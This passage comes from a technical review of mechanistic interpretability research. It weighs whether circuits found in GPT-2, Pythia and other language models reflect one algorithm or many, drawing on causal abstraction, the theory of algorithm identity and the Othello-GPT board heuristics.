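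Circuits A and B are much more alike in their parts than in their connections. Each uses about 70% of the model's parts, and the overlap between the two sets is 64%. An attention head has the same weights in both circuits, so it may do the same job in both if it receives enough of its usual input.

### Twenty circuits with a common core

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The resulting circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers see this small overlap as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a single mechanism.

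Yet 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common, and together they would cover about 14,300 connections. The search repeatedly selected from a limited pool of connections even though it was penalized for reusing them. The 11 common connections score over 90% by themselves, so the 20 circuits share a small core that can do most of the task. The overlap figure doesn't show this because it counts every connection equally.

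Within that core, the researchers found a circuit of three connections that scores 86.7% on its own. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to attention head 10.7, and then to the output. Removing these three connections lowered the larger circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, it found no circuit that scored above 80%.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that no component is indispensable, partly because the search found good circuits without the three connections when all the sentences had the same name order. But when the order is fixed, the right name is always in the same position. In sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, it always comes first. A circuit could pick the name in that position without detecting which name occurs twice, but this would be a different rule and would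 fail on the mixed task.

### Whether the intact model uses the three-connection circuit

Head 10.7 is the suppression head that lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model, so it is surprising to find it at the centre of a circuit that chooses "Mary". The head probably behaves differently in isolation.

Signals called queries and keys determine where a head attends, and signals called values carry information from the tokens it attends to. The three-connection circuit supplies only the values. Without any input to its queries and keys, the head should attend equally to every word. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so if the head still suppresses whatever it attends to, it will lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. This explanation is inferred from the head's known behaviour, and Chen and colleagues do not report it as a result.

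If this is right, the circuit finds the answer by counting mentions, whereas the same head in the intact model attends mainly to "Mary" and works against the correct answer. In that case, a subgraph can perform a task in isolation by a rule that the intact model does not use.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. The three connections form a chain, so when the circuit runs alone, cutting one link disables it as completely as cutting all three. In the intact model, cutting any one link left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. A simple chain cannot produce that pattern, so the connections must also affect the answer through other parts of the model. Since 31% is well below chance, the damaged model usually preferred the wrong name instead of guessing.

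### Why removing circuit A disables the model

In the table for circuits A and B, B scored 100% alone, but removing A leaves the model at 46%, roughly the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections are still in place. If B were an independent second mechanism, the model should have kept answering correctly.

One possible explanation is that B needs some of the 96 connections it shares with A. These probably include the three-connection chain, since the search found no accurate circuits for the mixed task without it. A and B would then have the same core with different additions. Running B without the 96 connections would test this.

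Alternatively, B may work only when the rest of the model is inactive. Removing A leaves about 30,000 other connections active, and some of them may make the wrong name more likely.

The search itself may also be responsible for the near-chance accuracy when A is removed. Its completeness term rewards circuits whose removal leaves the model near chance. A circuit can do this by including every part that helps with the task, or by including connections whose removal disrupts the rest of the model. Because the search selected for near-chance accuracy, that result is weak evidence that A contains everything the model uses for the task.

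Chen and colleagues write that the different circuits are already present and active when the model runs normally. A circuit's accuracy in isolation cannot establish this, because a model in normal use never runs with 96% of its connections set to zero. Yu and colleagues defend setting the connections outside the circuit to zero as the strictest test, since average values can still carry information about the task. They found that circuits from earlier methods often fell to near-random accuracy under this test. Passing it shows that a circuit is sufficient by itself, but a circuit optimized to work with the other connections set to zero may behave differently when they are active.

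Circuits found for the same task also vary less when they have to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues tried another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. When circuits only had to pick the right name out of two, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%.

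### A counting argument for many circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which they call the distributive dense circuit hypothesis. They assume that each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's scores on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects.

1. Count the possible circuits. With $E$ connections available, there are $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of size $s$.
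2. Divide the range of possible scores into cells of width $\delta$. If no connection changes a score by more than $B$, the number of cells is at most $(\lceil 2sB/\delta \rceil + 1)^D$, where $D$ is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of scores recorded for each.
3. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall in the same cell and give almost the same scores.
4. If those scores are also close enough to the full model's, both circuits give the model's answers.

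The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of prompts, which severely limits the argument. The proof counts one connection for each attention head and each MLP, or 156 in GPT-2 small. That allows fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits of a given size, while the upper bound on the number of cells is at least $2^D$ for $D$ prompts. With 156 or more prompts, the count no longer guarantees that any two circuits match. The finer graph in the experiments allows far more circuits, but the same problem arises with more prompts.

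Being in the same cell also guarantees only that two circuits agree with each other. The theorem assumes that their scores stay close to the full model's, which is harder to show. The assumption that effects add up is also doubtful when the search silences nearly all of the model. The argument makes it plausible that large networks have many circuits for the same task, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small uses several mechanisms.

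### The copying task and its 75 circuits

Chen and colleagues compared circuits by their connections and by their accuracy on the task the search had selected them for. Neither comparison shows whether two circuits compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues added three tests that bear on this question. They ran circuits on kinds of input the search had not used, swapped internal states in the intact model, and checked their methods on networks known to use two different rules.

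The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Each prompt had five random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, after which the model should predict the target. The researchers sorted whole-word tokens into four bands by how often they occurred in the training data, and drew each prompt from a single band. Each band had 703 tokens, matched for length across bands. In a fifth, control condition, they mixed the bands and chose tokens in proportion to their frequency. The copying rule was the same throughout, so differences between circuits could not come from a change in the task.

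The researchers used ACDC, a method that tests each connection in a model by swapping its signal for the one from a prompt in which random tokens replace the repeated five. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC discards the connection. The researchers ran three searches in each of five conditions on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found 75 circuits.

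The circuits' structure suggested that the models processed rare and common words differently. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands (38.5% versus 36.6% in the largest model). The difference was small but statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. The share of connections that appeared in every condition fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest, which may mean that larger models have more specialized circuitry.

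In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to size, because the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the connections in the smaller ones and so can do most of what the smaller ones do.

### Transfer efficiency and the shared core

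To test for specialization more directly, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the universal core, the connections found in all five conditions. They added the connections specific to one condition $b$ and measured how much accuracy rose. Let $\Delta_b$ be the rise on condition $b$ itself and $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ the rise on another condition $b'$. Transfer efficiency is the average rise on the four other conditions divided by the rise on the original one:

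$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{b' \neq b}\Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}.$$

A value of 1 means the added connections help every condition equally, while a value near 0 means they help only with the kind of input the search used to find them.

| Pythia model | Rise on own condition (points) | Rise on the others (points) | Transfer efficiency | Interchange accuracy across bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
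| 70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81.4% | 46.6% |
| 160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 92.6% | 96.2% |
| 410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| 1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94.4% | 98.5% |
| 1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97.0% | 97.2% |

Random sets of the same number of connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Connections the search selected for rare words therefore helped almost as much with common words, and vice versa.

The paper is less clear about what counts as a "specific" connection. It defines the term as a connection found in only one condition. But the rises in the table equal the whole gap between the universal core and a condition's full circuit, and the paper also reports that connections found in only one condition contribute very little. The added sets therefore seem to include everything in a condition's circuit outside the universal core, much of which also appears in other conditions' circuits. If so, the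 table shows that entire circuits transfer well, but is weaker evidence about the connections unique to one condition. Separate evidence shows that between 87% and 93% of those unique connections turned up in only one of three searches, and that they scored 0% alone.

A small but statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on the original condition remained in all five models. It disappeared when the researchers set the removed connections to zero, and was no longer significant when they set them to average values. They conclude that the advantage probably comes from the ablation method. But the zero-ablation result is weak evidence for the three larger models, because they could barely perform the task with the removed connections set to zero.

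The universal core recovered 71% of full circuit accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A broader core, which included connections found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. If several connections can do the same job, different searches may keep different ones, so a strict intersection leaves out connections that do a job every circuit needs. This may also have happened in the series of 20 name circuits.

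The universal core contains a copying mechanism known from other work. Some heads attend to the previous token and record what it was. Later heads, called induction heads, use those records to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the typical induction pattern belonged to the universal core.

Circuits also varied when the kind of input stayed the same. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three searches on the same band. Yet across the five models, the circuits from these searches scored almost exactly as well on each other's test data as on their own.

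### Swapping states between frequency bands

Interchange interventions do not depend on which circuit a search finds. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the intact model on a prompt from one band and replaced its residual stream at the final position with the state from a prompt in another band. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the model then predicted the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The smallest model predicted the other prompt's target only 47% of the time, but it was also poor at the task.

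These swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 11 of 12 in the 160M model and layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model. By then the state may already contain the answer, so inserting it would transfer the answer regardless of how the model had computed it. High interchange accuracy therefore shows that the model represents its answers in the same way for rare and common words, but it is much weaker evidence that the earlier steps are the same. The transfer tests are better evidence for that.

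The researchers did find one effect of frequency, which was that the models settled on their final prediction later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61% to 72%). The cause is unclear, but the difference is compatible with a single mechanism that takes longer on rare words.

### A control with two known rules

Finding no specialization means little if the tests could not have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of each prompt was a cue for which rule to use. Under one rule, the right answer was the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the final token. Under the other, the model had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorized in training. Two prompts could differ only in the cue and have different right answers.

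Seven of the ten models learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then checked whether the rules relied on different parts of the model. If they did, removing the attention heads in the last three of the four layers would damage only copying, and removing the MLPs in those layers would damage only the memorized answers. Six models passed, and the researchers put them through the same procedure as the Pythia models.

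| Comparison | Overlap between circuits | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches for the same rule | 78.9% | 99.9% of original accuracy |
| Searches for different rules | 21.1% | Transfer efficiency of −5.6% |

Adding the connections for one rule did not help with the other. The procedure correctly identified two mechanisms in all six models, so the high transfer it found between frequency bands is not explained by a tendency to always report high transfer.

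However, the control was an easy case, because one rule depended on attention and the other on MLPs, and the researchers excluded the model in which the two did not separate cleanly. Two rules that use many of the same heads would be harder to tell apart. The researchers acknowledge that the control does not show whether their procedure would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model.

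### Subject–verb agreement and the limits of the study

The researchers repeated the main comparisons on a grammatical task. The Pythia models had to choose between "is" and "are" after a phrase like "the key near the cabinets", where the nearer noun differs in number from the subject. Another 75 circuits gave a similar result. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% across the three bands that the researchers could match for word length. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only the 410M model showed a significant advantage on the original band (1.9 points).

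The asymmetry found in the copying task did not appear in this one. Circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common words to rare ones. This supports the view that the earlier asymmetry came from circuit size. The researchers did not repeat the state swaps on this task, so the evidence for a single mechanism is weaker here.

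Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that, depending on the model, their copying experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. ACDC keeps or discards a connection at every position in the text at once, so the study cannot rule out that rare and common words use the same connection at different positions. The researchers also did not examine whether features inside a single head or MLP specialize.

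Results also depend on how strictly researchers evaluate a circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each part in the circuit, rather than only those the search selected. This looser standard raised the accuracy of the universal core by 22 to 85 points, which could make an incomplete circuit look almost complete.

The study directly supports two explanations for the variety of circuits: the search is unstable, and several small subgraphs can reproduce the same computation. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the models contain several independent pathways. Showing that would require removing more than one circuit and measuring the effect. Chen and colleagues need that stronger conclusion for their claim about parallel mechanisms. Neither group has tested whether circuits A and B respond the same way to unusual sentences, such as ones that repeat both names.

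### Circuits that do not transfer

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made larger changes than altering word frequency and found that transfer often failed. They built 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, for example using three people instead of two in the name task. They compared 136 pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

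| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other's variant | 43 |
| Only one of the two does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

In one of the tasks, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and must say what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of name-task circuits transferred in both directions.

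The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. They could reflect different mechanisms that partly overlap, or a larger circuit that contains a smaller one, as in the copying task. A sentence with three names may need extra steps. Rai and colleagues also counted any shortfall larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be minor. They regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. All seven came from the name and box tasks rather than from addition or sequence copying.

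The seven pairs had a median overlap of 45%. Circuits from different frequency bands in the largest Pythia model overlapped by only 37% but still worked on each other's inputs. The two studies used different search methods and models, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but neither result suggests that a low overlap is a sign of different mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues also showed that one circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition failed completely on the box task. A single search on an equal mixture of the two tasks produced a circuit that reproduced 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on boxes. Of its connections, 15% had appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both.

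This result shows a limitation of testing whether circuits transfer between conditions, which can detect only differences in mechanism from one condition to another. If a model used two heuristics for copying and both were equally common in every frequency band, each band's circuit would contain both heuristics, and all the circuits would transfer well between bands.

### How the picture changes with the size of the parts

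Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether circuits are consistent across examples of one task and specific to that task. They studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10% of parts that contributed most to the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of its examples. To measure specificity, they removed this circuit and compared the damage with that from removing another task's circuit.

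| Kind of part | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent across examples of a task but hardly specific to that task. Removing one task's circuit damaged a different task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them whole MLPs. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but different examples of the same task involved mostly different neurons.

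The choice of search method also had a large effect. These figures come from a method called EAP-IG. When Li and Subramani applied a second method to the same tasks, its circuits of heads and MLPs overlapped with EAP-IG's by only 23%. EAP-IG's circuits for two unrelated tasks overlapped more, by 56%, so overlap alone can be a misleading measure of whether two circuits share a mechanism.

In the neuron results, each example seems to draw on its own small set of rules. A bag of heuristics could produce this pattern, but so could a single scheme, as in the addition clusters of Llama-3.1-8B, where different sums depend most on different neurons.

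## When parallel mechanisms count as one algorithm

Researchers can agree about what each part of a network does and still disagree about how many algorithms it runs, as with the circles that networks use for addition. Zhong and colleagues describe the circles as copies of an algorithm running in parallel. McCracken and colleagues treat all the circles in a network as parts of one algorithm, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) calls them an "interacting plurality" and presents them as a first sign that language models rarely have a single mechanism for a task.

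### The polyphonic view

Queloz and Beckmann use "polyphony", the term for music in several independent voices, to describe systems whose answers come from many parallel mechanisms that complement, duplicate or override one another. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. A new panel arrives each day, reads the notes on a shared table and adds its own, and after the last day the jury has to give one verdict. Nobody presides, and some jurors are much better than others. The table corresponds to the residual stream and each panel to a layer.

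In a 2024 essay, Jacob Andreas similarly described language models as collections of competing mechanisms, in which a circuit that retrieves facts, a circuit that copies from the text and a simple model of short word sequences compete to influence the output. Andreas saw an advantage in this arrangement, because a model that has to answer in one pass through its layers could do little without quick heuristics.

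The addition circles are a weak example of competition, since they follow the same formula and normally support the same answer. Better evidence comes from tasks where reliable and unreliable methods conflict. Queloz and Beckmann cite Kim et al. (2025), who found a circuit that tests whether a syllogism is logically valid. Other mechanisms in the model respond to whether the statements are believable. If a valid argument contains an implausible premise, such as "all vegetations are institutions", these mechanisms can outweigh the logic circuit and make the model less likely to accept the argument. Rai et al. (2025) found a similar conflict in models balancing parentheses. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models already contained a working method.

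These mechanisms are hard to describe as copies of one rule. They respond to different properties of a strange syllogism and so give different answers, whereas copies would tend to give the same answer.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish two kinds of polyphony. In compositional polyphony, several mechanisms must combine because none can do the task alone, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate of a sum's size with its last digit. In realisational polyphony, more than one circuit can do the whole task. Their main evidence for the second kind is a set of circuits with little overlap, which Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. That evidence is weaker than the syllogism case, because a circuit's success in isolation does not show that the intact model uses it.

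Their view also counts against a common argument for the bag of heuristics. They call it a fallacy to infer from a crude heuristic that the model has no reliable method, since the heuristic may be part of one, as Claude's size estimate is. They describe Llama's addition circles as implementing a general and reliable algorithm. Their disagreement with McCracken and colleagues about addition is therefore mainly over whether to count the parts or the procedure that the parts carry out together.

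### No general test for the same algorithm

Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary programs. The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition of "algorithm" that would let two programs in different languages express the same algorithm, and two programs that compute the same function express different ones. Yanofsky (2006), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, describes a range from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that perform the same operation as one algorithm. Yanofsky considers the choice of where to draw the line subjective.

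Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise definition can do what Shore wanted. One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller and replaces the larger number with the remainder, so 48 and 18 become 18 and 12, then 12 and 6. Since 6 divides 12, the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6.

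Most mathematicians call both the division and subtraction versions Euclid's algorithm. But the subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who has not learned division could follow it. On a simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction, both versions carry out the same steps.

Whether two mechanisms count as one algorithm also depends on what people want the algorithm for. Suppose one program's output is another's input. A computer can store the whole intermediate result, which saves time, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it, which saves memory. Someone with plenty of time and memory may regard these as two implementations of the same algorithm, but someone short of memory will not.

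Even when one person judges for one purpose, program A may count as the same algorithm as B, and B as the same as C, without A counting as the same as C. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting one paper at a time, and then merging the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough small increases turn mergesort into insertion sort, which most people consider a different algorithm.

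Another chain leads from a step-by-step procedure to a table. A full decision tree with six levels contains 63 yes-or-no questions. One program asks six of them, choosing each question according to the previous answer. Another asks all 63 and looks up the combination of answers in a table. Between them are programs that look up the first $k$ answers in a table and then ask the remaining questions one at a time. Changing $k$ by one seems to change only the bookkeeping, so there is no obvious point where the procedure becomes a table. The same problem arises with the neurons in Llama that could be either a small table of remainders or the multiplication step of the Clock.

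Even without a general definition, a stated purpose can give us a reason to prefer one way of counting, so not every answer is arbitrary. Queloz and Beckmann want to know which outputs deserve trust, so it matters to them whether an unreliable mechanism can outweigh a reliable one. For the argument from redundancy, it matters more whether we can predict how the other parts will behave from how one part works.

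### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a more precise standard for a narrower question, whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it using two translations. One, $\tau$, converts the state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, $\omega$, converts each intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

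$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm. In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that. An interchange intervention tests this equation for one pair of inputs.

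Their example is a task psychologists use to study abstract thought. A child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) matches the relation in the second. Two smiling faces match two diamonds, but not a diamond and a square. An obvious algorithm is to check the first pair, check the second pair, and compare the results.

A hand-built network can check the first pair with two neurons. If the objects are coded as numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, one neuron outputs $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and the other outputs $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

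| Objects in the first pair | First neuron | Second neuron | Algorithm's variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | different |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | different |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | same |

The two neurons' outputs translate to "same" if they are equal and "different" otherwise. Neither neuron alone represents sameness. If an experimenter replaces both outputs from a "same" pair with those from a "different" pair, or vice versa, the network's final answer should flip, as it does in the algorithm.

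Algorithms are harder to match to trained networks. In 2024 Geiger and other co-authors studied a network that had learned this task and could not match the algorithm to any grouping of its neurons. They found a match after rotating the space of a layer's activations, so that they read the variables along directions that each combine several neurons. Most later work allows linear transformations of this kind.

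More elaborate translations produce odd results. For example, a circuit might have one part that checks the first pair and another that works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair, but its objects are the same exactly when the two parts have equal values, so the pair's relation can be inferred. Under a sufficiently flexible translation, this circuit therefore implements the three-step algorithm, although many people would feel that it does something else.

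### Many algorithms in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests of this kind identify only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible subset.

They took two ways of building XOR from simpler logical operations and searched the network for places that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 mappings that passed the interchange test perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm. They also searched in the other direction, starting with circuits, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly in isolation. On average, each of these circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logical operations.

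When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts overstate the disagreement about algorithms. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations, but one algorithm would fit in several places if the network contained copies of it. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so there are few inputs on which the candidates could differ. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, although the decline levelled off at about four operations. Still, both candidate algorithms passed every test in the same network, so passing an interchange test does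 not show that a network uses one algorithm rather than another.

### Any algorithm in any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible translation of each layer's activations, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions.

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
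2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain most of the result. Because a layer still contains the whole input, the translation can compute whatever variable the algorithm needs. It can then select activations that make the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer, so the translation performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

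Experiments confirmed that this can happen. The researchers used the name task and a simple algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so in practice the problem extends beyond networks that meet the fifth condition. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer translation gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

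The theorem shows that a suitable translation exists, but not that researchers could find it from a limited set of examples or that it would work on new ones. For one algorithm in the equality task, even the flexible translations stayed at about 50%, probably because they were too small.

Given these results, the simplicity of the translation counts as part of the evidence. Feucht and colleagues fitted one formula to Llama's plain sums and used it to change answers about months. A formula that simple has little capacity to add structure that was not already there. A large trained translation that achieved the same thing would be much less convincing.

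### Why "add up all the heuristics" is not enough

A sceptic can argue that unity is trivial, even without any translation. The outputs of a network's parts add up in the residual stream, so "run every heuristic and add up the results" describes what the network does. If that description counts as an algorithm, every bag of heuristics is a single algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues' answer to the problem raised by Sutter's theorem also helps here. They accept that a network may implement many algorithms in a minimal sense, but deny that all of them explain its behaviour. A good explanation describes a system's competence compactly and predicts what it will do in new situations.

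To make the first requirement more exact, let $\ell$ be the length of a description. Treating $n$ parts as one algorithm shortens the account if

$$\ell(\text{rule}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\text{settings}_i) < \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\text{part}_i).$$

The left side states a common rule once and gives the settings that turn it into each part, while the right side describes every part in full. "Add up all the heuristics" fails this test because it needs a full description of each heuristic, plus an instruction to add them.

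The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 shows how large the difference can be. Apart from the strength of each circle, a description of the network needs only the rule for a circle and the frequencies the network uses. There are 56 possible frequencies, so naming five takes about 29 bits.

Earlier in training, the same network memorized answers that also fit a short rule, "give the remainder of the pair's sum". But it had memorized answers only for the training pairs, a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and specifying which pairs those were takes about 11,000 bits.

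If the network had memorized all 12,769 answers, its description would be short again because it would not need a list. A complete lookup table can therefore count as one algorithm. It would still be a different algorithm from the circles, because the two descriptions lead to different predictions about what happens inside the network. The short description must explain the mechanism. A short formula for the outputs is not enough, since addition has one however a network performs it.

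Prediction is the second requirement. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child uses the three-step algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to compare shapes with arrows. We couldn't predict this from a list of the child's responses to shapes and faces. Similarly, Huang et al. (2025) found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a language model, using only linear translations, helped predict whether the model would handle altered versions of a task. For example, one task was to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and an altered version gave the price in Turkish lira.

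The two requirements can conflict. "The network combines approximate cosets" is short, but it doesn't predict which inputs a Pizza circle will get wrong. Descriptions can also be too exact. Suppose a network follows the three-step algorithm but treats one particular pair of different objects as matching. An account that includes this exception is more accurate, but Geiger and colleagues point out that the simpler account may explain more. The simpler account also lets us call the exception a mistake.

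The length of a description also depends on the vocabulary, as relabelling the numbers in modular multiplication showed. A short description that predicts well is therefore good evidence that the parts share a rule, while failing to find such a description is weaker evidence that they have nothing in common.

By this standard, the circles within one modular addition network count as one algorithm. The mechanisms that respond to a syllogism's logic and those that respond to its believability do not, because no short rule with different settings produces both. Llama's arithmetic falls between these cases. One formula covers the clusters in layer 18, but the neurons that favour numbers from 250 to 259 or multiples of 8 need separate entries. On this account, unity is a matter of degree, as we would expect from the chains of sorting programs.

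### Othello-GPT's board rules

Othello-GPT is a harder case because it has many rules that each apply to only one part of the board. The model has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, and it was trained on games of random legal moves. Researchers can read the board state from its activations with a linear classifier that labels each square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they edit the activations to change this board state, the model's predicted moves change to fit the new position.

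*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can extract it from the network's state. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seems to qualify. But a network can compute the same board state by many different methods, so finding a single representation does not show that a single algorithm produced it.

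The most detailed evidence about the procedure is in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a training programme run by the researcher Neel Nanda. A move in Othello is legal if a straight line from the chosen empty square passes over one or more opposing pieces and then reaches one of the player's own. The report counts 1,036 possible lines of this kind.

One template generates all of them: a line of one or more opposing pieces with an empty square at one end and the player's own piece at the other. In a row of eight squares, 21 pairs of squares have at least one square between them. Either square in a pair can be the empty one, so each row has 42 patterns and the eight rows have 336. The columns add another 336 and the diagonals add 364, for a total of 1,036.

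The researchers found 610 neurons that detect these patterns. Each responds, with very few errors, when the board contains any of a group of patterns. Even counting only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal, 75% of the patterns have a detector in layers 4 to 6. With a looser standard of accuracy, the figure rises to 91%. Removing the detectors in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding moves by 1.5% on average. Removing those in layer 7, the last layer, raised it by 15%, so the detectors there make those moves less likely.

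The researchers' best guess was a bag of independent heuristics. One commenter replied that any fast parallel computation would look like this. A program that checks for legal moves in a loop performs many local checks, one after another. If a machine performs them all at once, the loop disappears, and an observer could mistake the program for a mass of unrelated rules.

The commenter suggested a test from the theory of circuits. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a problem for every input size takes a family of circuits. Theorists call the family uniform if one program can generate all its members. Likewise, if a short program could generate Othello-GPT's rules, the rules might be one algorithm that runs in parallel.

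Another commenter doubted that a more general rule would save the network any computation. Even a check that worked anywhere on the board would have to run separately for every square, because the network evaluates all moves at once. A transformer also cannot feed the board state it computed for one move back into its early layers for the next. It therefore cannot work through the game move by move, which can take up to 60 steps, because the model has only eight layers. Rules tied to particular squares may be close to the best this kind of network can do, and their presence is little evidence either way about whether they share a common template.

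The template for legal moves is only partial evidence of unity in the network, because it describes the rules of the game. Any network that predicts legal moves has to distinguish these 1,036 patterns, just as any network that adds has to produce sums. The network's unity depends on whether its detectors work the same way at different squares. The researchers don't give a rule for how the neurons divide the patterns among them, and if the division is arbitrary, a full account would need a long list of which neurons detect which patterns.

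A better test case is a rule that the game does not require. A move on A4 can trigger this rule, which sometimes wrongly marks pieces on B4 and C4 as the opponent's. If the rule is one instance of a template, the network should have a similar neuron for A5, B5 and C5 that makes the same mistake, but there is no reason to expect one if the rule is a separate heuristic.

Some of the network's neurons do not fit any template for lines of pieces. They respond to the number of moves played so far, which helps because the corners and edges become available only later in the game. The model also ranks an illegal move first about 0.01% of the time, which a simple Othello program would never do. The network therefore most likely uses a few templates, each repeated across the board, along with some rules of other kinds.

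### One task, several tasks and one goal

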